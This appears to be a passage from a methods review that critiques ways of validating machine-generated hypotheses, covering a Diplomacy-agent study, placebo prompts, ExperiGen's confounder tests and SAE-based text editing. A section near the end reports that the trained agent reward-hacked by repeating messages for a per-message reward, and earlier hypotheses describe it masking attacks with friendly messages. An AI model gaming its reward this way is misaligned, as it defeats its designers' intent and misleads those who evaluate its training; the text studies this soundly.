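Most studies rely on one or two of these checks. Yan and colleagues applied four to their hypotheses about how an AI agent's play changed as it learned Diplomacy. Experts first rated the hypotheses. Language models then used them to make predictions, and after that people did the same. In the fourth check, an untrained agent received some of the hypotheses as advice. The hypotheses that the experts rated highest did worst in both prediction tests.

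### The agent and the three proposers

The agent played France. It negotiated with the other six powers by message, kept a private diary and gave orders to its armies and fleets. The researchers analysed two training runs, one in which the agent kept improving and one in which it stopped improving.

The first proposer was the staged summariser described earlier, which condensed whole transcripts before a stronger model wrote hypotheses. One hypothesis was that the agent increasingly uses friendly messages to hide an attack, often by proposing peace just before it.

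The second proposer used single SAE features. The researchers ran the transcripts through Google's model Gemma 3 and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 262,000 features to record which features were active in the agent's own text. They then looked for features whose activity rose or fell during training. One measure was the Spearman correlation between a feature's total activity in a transcript and the training batch number. This correlation compares rankings instead of raw values. A language model then described the features in words.

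Totals like these can mislead if transcripts get longer during training, because almost any feature's total will then rise. About 60% of the features were positively correlated with the batch number, which longer transcripts could produce. The researchers also counted keywords for features such as references to Napoleon and royal titles, adjusting for the length and number of the agent's actions. These counts closely followed the features' activity, so length probably doesn't explain those patterns.

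In the third proposer, a language model sorted the described features into themes and wrote one hypothesis for each theme. For instance, four features that became more active during training formed a theme about Napoleon. A similar hypothesis, "Imperial Roleplay", is that the agent increasingly adopts the persona of an emperor, using royal titles and grandiose rhetoric.

### What the experts preferred

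Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses: 14 based on summaries, 20 on single features and 20 on grouped features. They saw an explanation and three examples for each hypothesis, in random order, without being told which proposer had written it. They answered yes or no to two questions: whether the hypothesis helped them understand how behaviour changed, and whether they could apply it clearly to new examples.

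The summary-based hypotheses scored highest, averaging 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.86 for interpretability. With three raters and 14 hypotheses, that is 38 and 36 yes answers out of 42. Grouped features did better than single ones.

The developers had built and debugged the training system, so they were qualified to judge what is worth investigating. But the task didn't require them to check the hypotheses against the transcripts, and three good examples can't show that a hypothesis is true.

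The instructions may also have favoured the summaries. Their example of a helpful hypothesis was that the agent increasingly uses "strategic deception to mislead opponents about intentions", which is almost the same as the summariser's hypothesis about hidden attacks. Their example of an unhelpful one was that a token appears at the end of sentences, and a single SAE feature often detects patterns like this.

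### What helped the model judges

In the second check, a language model judge read two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five training batches and one from the last five, and had to say which came earlier. The researchers asked once without the hypothesis and once with it, using judges from three model families. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

The ranking reversed, with 21% of the summary-based hypotheses passing, compared with 45% of single features and 90% of grouped features. If these were the 54 hypotheses that the developers had rated, the percentages correspond to 3 of 14, 9 of 20 and 18 of 20. Luck can't explain a gap this large, since testing 54 useless hypotheses at the 5% level would produce only two or three significant results, including those that lowered accuracy.

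One reason for the reversal is that the excerpts are short. Each shows 0.5% of a transcript of about 50,000 tokens. A passage that short can easily include royal titles, but it usually can't include both a peace offer and the attack that follows, because they happen at different points in the game. A true hypothesis about the course of a whole game can therefore fail this test.

Another reason is that the grouped hypotheses were better suited to the task. The instructions for grouping features were to write three to five sentences, using concrete words and phrases, that were specific enough to distinguish samples from different classes, with early and late training given as an example. The summariser's instructions were to describe the behaviour concisely. These instructions, rather than the autoencoder, may explain some of the difference between 21% and 90%.

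A filter that removed uninteresting features before grouping doesn't explain the success of the grouped hypotheses. When Yan and colleagues applied the same filter to single features, more of them passed, but still fewer than among the groups. Skipping the filter before grouping made little difference.

### Choosing excerpts that show the feature

If a feature was supposed to increase, the researchers took the late excerpt from a place where the feature was active and drew the early one at random. For summary-based hypotheses, which have no feature to measure, they chose a passage around a citation.

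This choice can make a false hypothesis look useful. Suppose that royal titles appear in 10% of excerpts both early and late in training, so the claim that they become more common is false. The chosen late excerpt always has a title, but only one early excerpt in ten does. A judge who picks the excerpt with a title is therefore right in 90% of the pairs and can guess in the rest. In general, the expected accuracy is

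accuracy = 1 − *r*/2

where *r* is the share of early excerpts with the feature. Here it is 95%. With random excerpts from both periods, the same judge would score 50%, because the titles are no more common late in training than early.

The test with chosen excerpts therefore mainly shows whether a judge can recognise the feature from its description. For SAE features, the correlation with training is separate evidence that the feature became more common. The summary-based hypotheses have no such measurement.

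Yan and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing excerpts. These are the average gains in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Hypotheses based on | Chosen excerpts | Random excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Single SAE features | 8.0 | 7.0 |

Using random excerpts barely reduced the gain, which suggests that the choice of excerpts did not produce most of it for these two kinds of hypothesis. But the comparison leaves out grouped features, which had the 90% pass rate.

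Random excerpts also worked surprisingly well. If a judge was guessing without the hypothesis, a feature would need to be about 14 percentage points more common in late excerpts than in early ones to raise accuracy by 7 points. Some features may have changed that much, but if they didn't, part of the gain came from something else, such as a general hint about what late play looks like. The averages for random excerpts may not be very precise, because these need larger samples to be reliable, which is partly why the researchers preferred chosen excerpts.

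The table also qualifies the reversal. On average, summary-based hypotheses helped the judges as much as single features did, although less than half as many passed the significance test. This could happen if a few summary-based hypotheses helped a lot and many features helped a little. Someone who wants a single good hypothesis might do equally well with either proposer.

Neither way of choosing excerpts tests whether the patterns would recur in a new training run, which would be the equivalent of held-out data. The excerpts come from the run that the proposers had already analysed, so a change peculiar to that run could also pass.

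### What helped people

The third check repeated the task with 32 volunteers, who had a chance to win $25. They judged excerpts for 18 hypotheses, 12 from grouped features and 6 from summaries. Each hypothesis had five pairs of excerpts. Each participant answered up to five questions without a hypothesis, then saw the same five pairs again with one.

Accuracy was above the baseline for 7 of the 12 grouped features and 1 of the 6 summary-based hypotheses:

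| Hypothesis about what changes during training | Based on | Accuracy with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres of Sovereignty: more claims such as "my territory" | Features | 100% | +52 |
| Increasing Anti-German Focus | Summaries | 89% | +41 |
| Imperial Roleplay | Features | 83% | +35 |
| Ultimatums: more of them | Features | 80% | +32 |
| Coalition Building: more alliances against a shared enemy | Features | 75% | +27 |
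| Game-Theoretic Reasoning: more analysis of others' motives | Features | 71% | +23 |
| Military Strength Assertion: more threats of force | Features | 62% | +15 |
| Machiavellian Self-Reflection: more reflection on its own manipulation | Features | 60% | +12 |
| Reciprocal Exchange: more offers of specific concessions | Features | 46% | −2 |
| Formal Non-Aggression Pacts: more proposals for them | Features | 33% | −15 |
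| Increasing Diplomatic Aggression | Summaries | 33% | −15 |
| Corrupted Text Output: more garbled text | Features | 29% | −19 |
| Tool/Environment Errors: fewer of them | Features | 25% | −23 |
| Increasing Diplomatic Deception | Summaries | 25% | −23 |
| Increasing Risk Tolerance | Summaries | 22% | −26 |
| Decreasing Early Elimination | Summaries | 20% | −28 |
| Foreign Language Diplomacy: more messages in other languages | Features | 20% | −28 |
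| Decreasing Tool Friction: less trouble submitting orders | Summaries | 0% | −48 |

People were 25% accurate with the hypothesis about deception, which closely resembles the example answer in the developers' instructions. The average of all 18 accuracies is 48.5%, almost exactly what people achieved without help. Grouped features average 57% and summary-based hypotheses about 32%, the same order as with the model judges. But the success rate for grouped features is far below 90%. Twelve coin tosses would give seven or more heads 39% of the time.

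This is a poor result, given that the researchers again picked excerpts where the feature was active. Anyone who could spot the feature should have been right nearly every time, but many participants apparently couldn't spot it. For foreign languages, Yan and colleagues report that several pairs contained no example of the behaviour. They add that several of the features are subtle and hard for people to distinguish in short excerpts.

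The scores far below 50% need a different explanation, since people who ignored a useless hypothesis would score about 50%. All three hypotheses about something becoming rarer had low accuracies, at 0%, 20% and 25%. Perhaps participants looked for the excerpt with the described behaviour and chose it as the later one, although the hypothesis implied the opposite. If so, the low scores come from a confusing question and don't count against the hypotheses. Asking people which excerpt shows more trouble with the tools, instead of which came later, would distinguish a confusing question from a wrong hypothesis.

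### How much the human results can show

Every change in the table equals the accuracy minus 48%, apart from rounding. The researchers therefore seem to have compared all 18 hypotheses with one pooled baseline, although they had collected answers for the same pairs with and without each hypothesis. Some pairs are easier than others, so a pooled baseline overstates the gain for hypotheses tested on easy pairs and understates it for those tested on hard ones. For example, if people could already sort the five pairs for "Imperial Roleplay" without help, its 35-point gain is too large.

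The 32 participants each answered at most five questions with a hypothesis, so they gave at most 160 such answers, or about nine per hypothesis. At least 117 of the study's 277 responses must therefore have been given without a hypothesis. The reported accuracies of 89% (8 of 9) and 71% (5 of 7) fit these smaller counts, and neither is possible with the 15 answers per hypothesis that an even split of all 277 would give.

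With so few answers, the usual approximation for a confidence interval is unreliable, and for a score of 100% it gives an interval with no width. An exact calculation from the probabilities of each possible score gives these results:

| Correct answers | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 15 | 80% | 52% to 96% |
| 8 of 9 | 89% | 52% to nearly 100% |
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 35% to 97% |
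| 5 of 7 | 71% | 29% to 96% |
| 2 of 9 | 22% | 3% to 60% |

Most of these intervals include the baseline of 48%. Even with 15 answers, a hypothesis would need about 80% accuracy to be clearly above the baseline. With eight or nine answers, only the results at the very top and bottom of the list clearly differ from it. The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals, because several people judged the same five pairs and the baseline is also an estimate.

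The order of the questions is another problem, because everyone answered first without the hypothesis and had already read both excerpts by the second round. Some may have changed their answers only because they read the excerpts again. Showing half of the participants the pairs twice without any hypothesis would have measured this effect.

The study gives some evidence that people found the summary-based hypotheses harder to use on short excerpts. We can't tell from it which of the middle dozen hypotheses help, and a 15-point gain in this table isn't enough reason to believe a hypothesis.

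### Turning the hypotheses into advice

In the fourth check, the researchers added ten hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained agent based on the model Qwen3. The agent played France in ten games with this advice and ten without it, while the other six powers always had the standard instructions. Its average score was 38.20 without the advice and 43.65 with it, an increase of 14.2%.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, describe the software for running such games and define the score as

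score = last year alive + supply centres held + (final year − winning year, if the player wins)

Supply centres are the territories that decide the game. A player who survives gets credit for every year up to the end, so surviving longer and conquering territory both raise the score. A percentage gain in score also depends on how the years are counted. If two players both survive for 25 years and hold 10 and 15 centres, their scores are 35 and 40. The second player's score is 14% higher, though that player holds 50% more centres.

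Yan and colleagues report a significant improvement, with *t* = 2.91 and *p* = 0.006. The *t*-value is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error. With *n* games in each group, and assuming that the published spreads of 8.06 and 2.24 are standard deviations, it is

*t* = (43.65 − 38.20) / √(8.06²/*n* + 2.24²/*n*)

The paper doesn't show this calculation, but anyone can repeat it from the published figures:

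| Games per group | *t* | p-value | 95% confidence interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 0.054 | −0.1 to 11.0 |
| 20 | 2.91 | 0.006 | 1.7 to 9.2 |

The published values match 20 games per group, but the paper describes ten. Either the researchers played 40 games, or the calculation used the total number of games as the size of each group. With ten games per group, the result just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A version of the test that allows for unequal spreads gives a p-value between 0.06 and 0.07. If the published spreads were standard errors rather than standard deviations, *t* would be 0.65.

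The versions of the paper don't settle the question. The abstract that Yan and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives the same gain of 14.2%. The November 2026 version also gives that gain, and it still describes ten games per group and reports a *t* of 2.91. The gain may well be real, but it is safer to treat the evidence as borderline until someone clarifies the number of games.

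The spread was more than three times as large with the advice as without it, so the advice seems to have helped a lot in some games and little or not at all in others. A few very good games could account for much of the average gain.

### Good advice can be a bad description

If the gain is real, the added instructions helped Qwen3 play better. But the hypotheses are about how another agent changed during training, which the experiment didn't measure. Advice to form alliances against a common enemy could improve an untrained player's results whether or not the trained agent had learned to do so.

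Advice that isn't derived from hypotheses about a training run can also improve play. Duffy and colleagues wrote aggressive instructions by hand to stop models from holding their units in place. The strongest version told the model that holding meant a "0% WIN RATE" and that its units were conquistadors. With these instructions, the small model Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, compared with three of ten before. Several of the ten hypotheses also encourage an assertive style, through ultimatums, threats of force and bold opening moves, so they may have helped for the same reason.

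Besides the hypotheses, the added text included a statement that the patterns went with successful training, and three excerpts for each pattern. Qwen3 could therefore copy the tone and some of the moves from 30 excerpts. Some of the excerpts don't fit the advice they are meant to illustrate. One example of "Calculated Risk-Taking" is a plan to "secure safe moves, avoid early conflict", which wouldn't teach the agent to take risks even if it helped in some other way.

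The ten hypotheses also don't all fit Yan and colleagues' description of them as top-performing hypotheses from grouped features. The advice to focus on Germany and the advice to take risks match two of the summariser's hypotheses. Three of the ten had scored below the baseline with people: reciprocal exchange, non-aggression pacts and risk tolerance. "Imperial Roleplay" was left out despite having one of the highest scores.

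The agent received all ten together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test the hypotheses individually. Removing one at a time would show which ones affect the score. Here too, a control group given advice based on failed hypotheses would show whether the content matters. Showing that a behaviour became more common during training would still require counting it in early and late transcripts.

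### Two patterns that a program can count

The study's most convincing findings about training concern behaviour that is easy to count. The agent earned a small reward of 0.02 for each message it sent during the phases when players move their units. Judging by one SAE feature, it had begun sending the same message repeatedly. This is a form of reward hacking, earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

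While looking into this, the researchers noticed that the agent also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. They searched the transcripts for both kinds of repetition with regular expressions, a way of describing text patterns to a program. The counts agreed with the activity of the two features, and both kinds of repetition became more frequent late in the successful run. This check tests the claim directly, without relying on a model to guess which excerpt came later or a reader to judge whether a passage sounded imperial.

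The second pattern involves the two training runs, whose rewards looked alike until batch 9, when the successful run pulled ahead. From batch 6 on, a classifier that used 20 SAE features could already tell the runs apart. Its area under the ROC curve rose above 0.8, meaning it would rank a random transcript from one run above a random transcript from the other more than 80% of the time. Most of its ability to separate the runs came from a single feature, which detected the command for ending a phase of the game. Only the successful agent learned to use that command correctly.

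A program could count that command in any future run, so it would be a practical warning sign if it predicts failure. That still needs to be tested on new runs, because the researchers had only one run of each kind and already knew which had failed.

The explanation for the duplicates is less certain than the counts. At ICLR, Yan and colleagues described a novel pattern in which rewarded behaviour generalises to similar, unrewarded actions. In the abstract of the November version, they say only that they found "a surprising reward hacking behavior", though they still suggest in the text that the habit of repeating messages spread to the diary. That is plausible, but an agent that became more repetitive in general would also produce both kinds of duplicate. The researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training an agent without the reward for messages and counting its duplicate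 diary entries.

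## What a performance gain does not show

The advice in the Diplomacy experiment may have improved Qwen3's play without being true of the agent it was supposed to describe. Similarly, a false hypothesis can help a model or a person classify texts more accurately, while a true one may make no difference. A performance gain therefore needs control experiments before it counts as evidence about the data.

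### Irrelevant text can raise accuracy

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for instructions that improve a model's answers although they have nothing to do with the task. A language model wrote 24 candidates based on things like a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice. A filter rejected any that contained words linked to the task, such as "number" or "equation" for mathematics. The program then kept the five most accurate candidates and had the model write 24 variations on them. After three rounds of this, it tested the best one on new questions. These are the average accuracies over seven sets of questions:

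| Model | Best general reasoning prompt | Prompt optimised for the task | Irrelevant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% on a set of hard science questions with prompts made up mostly of meaningless characters, compared with 41.1% with the best general prompt. The gibberish prompts kept a few English words that specified the answer format, which may explain much of the gain. The model scored only 47% to 83% on school arithmetic with the general prompts, although arithmetic should be easy for a model of this size. It may often have run out of space or given its answer in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

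HypoGeniC and similar pipelines also keep hypotheses that raise accuracy on labelled examples. These hypotheses are at least about the task, but selecting them by accuracy can still favour a wording that helps for reasons unrelated to its content. Testing a hypothesis on a second model offers some protection against this. For example, the irrelevant prompt that gave OLMo 89.7% on arithmetic gave Qwen3.5-0.8B only 37.8%, while Qwen reached 53.2% with its own irrelevant prompt.

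A more direct control is to replace the hypothesis with an irrelevant one of the same length and form. For "Deceptive reviews dwell on luxury and high-end service", the replacement could be "Deceptive reviews mention the weather and the time of year", provided a count has shown that each topic is equally common in deceptive and genuine reviews. The rest of the prompt stays the same, including any instruction to think step by step.

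In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) requires added information to outperform both no information and a placebo that has the same form but lacks the relevant content. In one experiment, small code-writing models made new attempts at 40 difficult programming tasks. They passed the public tests on 10 tasks when given information about typical errors and on 12 when given the placebo. Forty tasks are too few to rule out a small benefit from the content, but these results do not suggest one.

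*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends a similar control, using random text, for studies that add worked examples to a prompt. The control requires only one more run of the model per text. The placebo has to be tested on the same task as the hypothesis, because the effect of extra text varies between tasks. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyzed 2,095 pairs of prompts and found that longer prompts were associated with higher accuracy on step-by-step tasks but lower accuracy on questions that require several linked facts.

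### False instructions can help too

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve a prompt by studying the answers it produced on 30 practice questions. In some runs, they replaced the correct answers with wrong ones. The resulting prompts did not do significantly worse on science questions, logic puzzles or arithmetic than prompts made with the correct answers, though the study could have missed small differences. The researchers think the prompts mostly taught general habits, such as reasoning step by step or answering concisely.

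One of the best prompts contained the false statement that the logic puzzles always have definite answers. The task in these puzzles is to work out which characters are telling the truth, and occasionally the correct answer is "unknown". The false statement raised the model's accuracy because the model had been giving up and answering "unknown" far too often. A more accurate instruction, to try several approaches before concluding "unknown", worked less well because the model often didn't follow it.

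A false hypothesis about hotel reviews could improve accuracy in the same way. Suppose half of the reviews are deceptive, and a model marks 30% of the deceptive reviews and 10% of the truthful ones as deceptive. Its accuracy is (30% + 90%)/2 = 60%. Any hypothesis that makes the model answer "deceptive" more often might raise these shares to 60% and 25%, and the accuracy to 67.5%. Telling the model that half of the reviews are deceptive, both with and without the hypothesis, would reduce this effect. The researcher should also check whether the model answers "deceptive" more often with the hypothesis than without it.

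### When the judge uses its own knowledge

A hypothesis can also lead the judge to use associations it already learned in training. A judge given the hypothesis "Deceptive reviews dwell on luxury" may associate deception with exaggeration in general and mark gushing reviews as deceptive even if they don't mention luxury. To prevent this, the researcher can ask the judge only whether each review matches the description "dwells on luxury and high-end service", without mentioning deception.

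When Liu, Yu and He did this, the results for the hotel reviews differed from the average over all five tasks:

| Hypotheses about hotel reviews | Judge asked whether the review is truthful | Judge asked only whether it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Average, written from examples | 59.7% | 51.8% |
| Average, written without examples | 57.0% | 56.7% |
| Best, written from examples | 68.5% | 64.6% |
| Best, written without examples | 69.1% | 64.0% |

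The accuracy of the average hypothesis written from examples fell almost to chance, so the judge was probably responsible for much of its apparent accuracy. The best hypotheses lost four or five points but still predicted the labels fairly well. The size of these drops is uncertain because the paper doesn't report the spread of the matching scores.

Another control is to reverse the hypothesis to "Truthful reviews dwell on luxury". If the judge relies only on the hypothesis, its accuracy should fall from 60% to 40%. If both versions score 60%, the judge isn't using the claim about luxury. The result is harder to interpret when the judge ignores the reversed version as implausible. A judge that only matches texts to a description avoids this problem, because the description is the same in both versions.

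### Testing hypotheses one at a time

When a prompt contains a list of hypotheses, as in the Diplomacy experiment, a false one can go unnoticed among the true ones. The researcher can remove one hypothesis at a time and see whether accuracy falls. Melcer and colleagues did this with the eight sections of their logic-puzzle prompt, and also tested each section alone. They found that the section with the false claim about definite answers was the one that affected accuracy.

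It is necessary to test each hypothesis alone and also to test the effect of removing it from the list, because either test can miss a hypothesis that helps. If a list contains "dwells on luxury" and "praises expensive amenities", removing either may not change performance even if both are true, because the other still covers the same reviews. Testing each one alone would show that both help. But a hypothesis that matters only in combination with another can fail when tested alone, even though removing it from the list changes performance.

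### True hypotheses that produce no gain

A hypothesis about a rare feature can't raise accuracy by much. Suppose that 4% of the reviews complain about the price of parking and that all of these are truthful. A judge that was guessing already got half of them right, so the hypothesis can add at most

share of texts with the feature × (1 − accuracy on those texts without the hypothesis) = 0.04 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.02

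or two percentage points. If the judge was already right about 75% of these reviews, the limit is one point.

Even the two-point gain is hard to detect. Adding a hypothesis to a prompt usually also changes some unrelated answers. If it changes 10% of them, half for the better and half for the worse, you need about 2,300 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Counting the feature directly is much easier. Since half of the reviews are truthful, the complaint appears in 8% of truthful reviews and in no deceptive ones, and about 100 reviews from each group are enough to detect that difference.

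Short excerpts have a similar effect. In the Diplomacy study, a 250-token excerpt could rarely show a pattern that develops over a whole game.

Sometimes the judge can't apply the hypothesis. Sengupta and colleagues analysed ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The first reply to a post changed the author's mind 19.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for later replies. A judge that reads a single reply can't determine whether it came first, but a program can by using the timestamps.

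A hypothesis may also produce little gain because the judge already uses the pattern, for example if it already treats exaggerated praise as a sign of deception. To measure how well the hypothesis predicts the labels without this overlap, researchers can ask a judge only whether each text matches the description, then compare its answers with the labels.

Finally, extra text can distract the model and hide a gain. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) examined why a model did worse when shown proposed solutions to a problem than when solving it from scratch. Solutions to unrelated problems caused much of the same decline, and 104 of the model's 192 wrong answers in that condition matched an answer shown in the prompt. Suppose a judge scores 60% without extra text, 56% with an irrelevant hypothesis and 60% with the real one. The real hypothesis beats the irrelevant one by four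 points, but İşcan's rule would reject it because it doesn't beat the original 60%. That makes sense for improving predictions, but not for finding out whether the hypothesis is true.

### Confounders pass these controls

A confounder produces a real difference between the groups, so changing the prompt can't expose it. Here is what each control should show for a hypothesis that raised accuracy:

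| Why accuracy rose | Irrelevant hypothesis | Reversed hypothesis | Judge only matches texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extra text improved care or formatting | Same gain | Same gain | Near chance |
| The judge used its own knowledge | Little or no gain | Some gain | Near chance |
| The feature is a sign of the label itself | No gain | Loss | Above chance |
| The feature is a sign of a confounder | No gain | Loss | Above chance |

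The last two rows are identical, so only a comparison that holds the suspected third factor fixed can distinguish them.

The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" in congressional speeches shows why. It is a procedural phrase, and members of the majority party use it about 3.2 times as often as members of the minority. Suppose it appears in 32% of the majority's speeches and 10% of the minority's, that each party gives half of the speeches in every session, and that party itself makes no difference:

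| Sessions | Republicans | Democrats | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican majority (95% of speeches) | 32% | 10% | +22 |
| Democratic majority (5% of speeches) | 10% | 32% | −22 |
| All speeches | 30.9% | 11.1% | +19.8 |

The rates are invented, but about 95% of the speeches in the real dataset come from sessions with a Republican majority. A random held-out sample would contain the same mix of sessions, so the 20-point difference would appear there too. It would disappear if both kinds of session had equal weight.

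### How ExperiGen looks for confounders

Sengupta and colleagues built ExperiGen, a two-agent system that looks for such explanations automatically. The Generator proposes hypotheses and has to avoid repeating those already accepted. The Experimenter tests them, measuring each feature with code or having a language model label the texts. The Experimenter's report includes possible other explanations, so the Generator can ask for a test that holds another factor fixed.

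These are the six steps that led ExperiGen to reject the hypothesis about unanimous consent:

| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the phrase predict a Republican speaker? | Yes, with a regression coefficient of 0.30 and about 53% accuracy |
| 2 | Who uses it? | Mostly members who manage routine business |
| 3 | Does the majority party use it more? | Yes, about 3.2 times as often |
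| 4 | Are both kinds of majority equally represented? | No, about 95% of speeches come from Republican-majority sessions |
| 5 | Does party still matter if majority status is held fixed? | No, the coefficient is 0.02 for party and 0.28 for majority status |
| 6 | What happens in a Congress with a Democratic majority? | Democrats use the phrase more often |

When Republicans hold the majority, Republican speeches are also majority-party speeches, so speeches from those sessions can't distinguish the two explanations. The fifth step therefore depends on the small share of speeches from other sessions. The sixth step is more convincing because it uses a Congress outside the original data, where the two explanations predict opposite results.

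This process can find a confounder only if the Generator proposes it and the dataset includes it. The Experimenter also makes mistakes. In a test on 20 published hypotheses, the default model, Qwen3-32B, correctly validated 70% of those that needed a simple test, 60% of those that required controlling for another factor and 50% of the most complex ones. The figures for OpenAI's o3 were 90%, 80% and 70%.

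The final wording can also go beyond the evidence. One accepted hypothesis about ChangeMyView was that replies posted between 30 minutes and two hours after the original post are the most persuasive. But an earlier step had shown that success declines steadily with time, with no best window.

### What the correction for repeated tests covers

ExperiGen tests up to *T* versions of each idea and accepts a version only if

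*p* < 0.05 / *T*

When four versions of an idea are tested, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. This doesn't correct for the number of ideas tested. If 30 false ideas each have an independent 5% chance of producing an accepted hypothesis, the chance that at least one does is 79%.

The correction may be too weak even for a single idea, because the Generator is given each result before it writes the next version. Sengupta and colleagues therefore needed a separate test for their comparison with other methods, and used a regression on held-out data with its own Bonferroni correction.

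### ExperiGen's results

Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's, compared with 20% to 25% for earlier methods. The paper calls this share the false discovery rate, but it depends on reviewers recognising false hypotheses, and they could miss a confounder that nobody thought of.

The counts behind such percentages are small. For the congressional speeches, the paper reports one spurious hypothesis out of 23 for ExperiGen, three out of 18 for HypotheSAEs and three out of eight for HypoGeniC. The 95% confidence interval for one out of 23 runs from almost zero to 22%, which includes the 17% for HypotheSAEs. ExperiGen probably rejects more spurious patterns, since it tests for confounders and the other methods don't, but these counts can't show how large the advantage is.

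Another experiment shows how little accuracy reveals about the individual hypotheses. Sengupta and colleagues replaced ExperiGen's statistical tests with a rule that accepted any hypothesis with more than 60% accuracy on validation data:

| Dataset | How hypotheses were accepted | Accuracy on texts from other sources | Significant hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Statistical tests | 85.1% | 16 |
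| Deceptive reviews | Accuracy above 60% | 80.3% | 5 |
| Headlines | Statistical tests | 65.2% | 18 |
| Headlines | Accuracy above 60% | 62.7% | 5 |

Accuracy fell by less than five points, while the number of significant hypotheses fell by about 70%. A list can therefore predict well even when few of its hypotheses are individually significant.

### A randomised experiment on sign-up forms

Sengupta and colleagues also tested one of ExperiGen's hypotheses in a live experiment with a large consumer brand. The hypothesis was that sign-up forms on web pages get 3.8 times as many sign-ups per visit when they are centred and have a soft shadow than other forms do. In the brand's existing data, the sign-up rate was 1.08% for forms with both features and 0.28% for all others. Both features remained significant after the Experimenter controlled for the form's position, the type of page and the date.

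The researchers preregistered the hypothesis and randomly split the traffic evenly between the existing design and a new one with both features. The new design produced about 15,100 sign-ups and the existing one 3,400, an increase of 344% (*p* < 10⁻⁶).

In the existing data, the centred forms might have been on pages whose visitors were more interested. A statistical control can correct for this only if someone has measured that interest. In the experiment, each visitor saw a randomly chosen design, so the two groups should have been alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the new design caused the increase.

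The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from centring the form, from the shadow, or from other differences between the designs. Testing the features separately would show this. In the existing data, centring was associated with a much smaller difference. Among forms in the middle of a page, the sign-up rate was 0.97% for centred forms and 0.78% for the others.

The experiment also can't confirm why the original dataset showed a ratio of 3.8, which could have come partly from a confounder even though the new design works. Conversely, a feature can be much more common on successful pages and have no effect when someone adds it to another page. A single success, with a hypothesis that the researchers chose, is also weak evidence of how many of ExperiGen's other hypotheses would pass the same test.

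### Editing texts to estimate a feature's effect

Researchers can test hypotheses about how texts affect readers with a similar experiment, in which they edit the texts. For example, they could add a promise of a secret to some headlines and randomly decide which version each reader sees. Changing only one feature is difficult, because adding the promise may also make a headline longer or more emotional, and either change could attract clicks.

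Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, make such changes with a sparse autoencoder. They first look for SAE features that differ between two groups of texts, such as civil and uncivil comments at city council meetings. As a language model writes new comments, they then strengthen or weaken one feature by changing its activity from *z* to

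*z*′ = *z* + α‖*a*‖

where *a* is the model's internal state and α sets the direction and strength of the change. Multiplying by the size of *a* keeps the change in proportion to the model's other activity. Since strong changes can make the text incoherent, they look for features that respond steadily to α while the text remains readable. In all three models they tested, features from the middle layers did best on this combined measure.

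The changes still affect other features. If making a text more luxurious also makes it more exaggerated, the combined effect looks like the effect of luxury alone in a simple comparison. Researchers usually control for the rest of the text using its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. But the embedding also contains the information about luxury, so holding it fixed leaves almost no variation in luxury to compare.

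Feldman and colleagues remove information about the target feature from the embedding before using it as a control. In one version, they predict each number in the embedding from the measured strength of the target feature and keep only the part the prediction doesn't explain. They tested the method in simulations with real texts and artificial outcomes, where they knew the true effects. The estimates were much closer to the true effects than those that controlled for the full embedding. Still, no adjustment can separate two features that every edit changes together.

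Editing also can't test a hypothesis about what causes people to write the way they do. Adding mentions of luxury to a truthful hotel review doesn't make it deceptive, so the edit can only show whether readers become more suspicious. To find out whether lying leads people to write about luxury, researchers could recruit hotel guests and randomly ask each one to review either a hotel they had stayed in or one they had never visited. The same kind of people would then write both groups of reviews for the same payment, so the difference between paid workers and TripAdvisor users couldn't explain the pattern.
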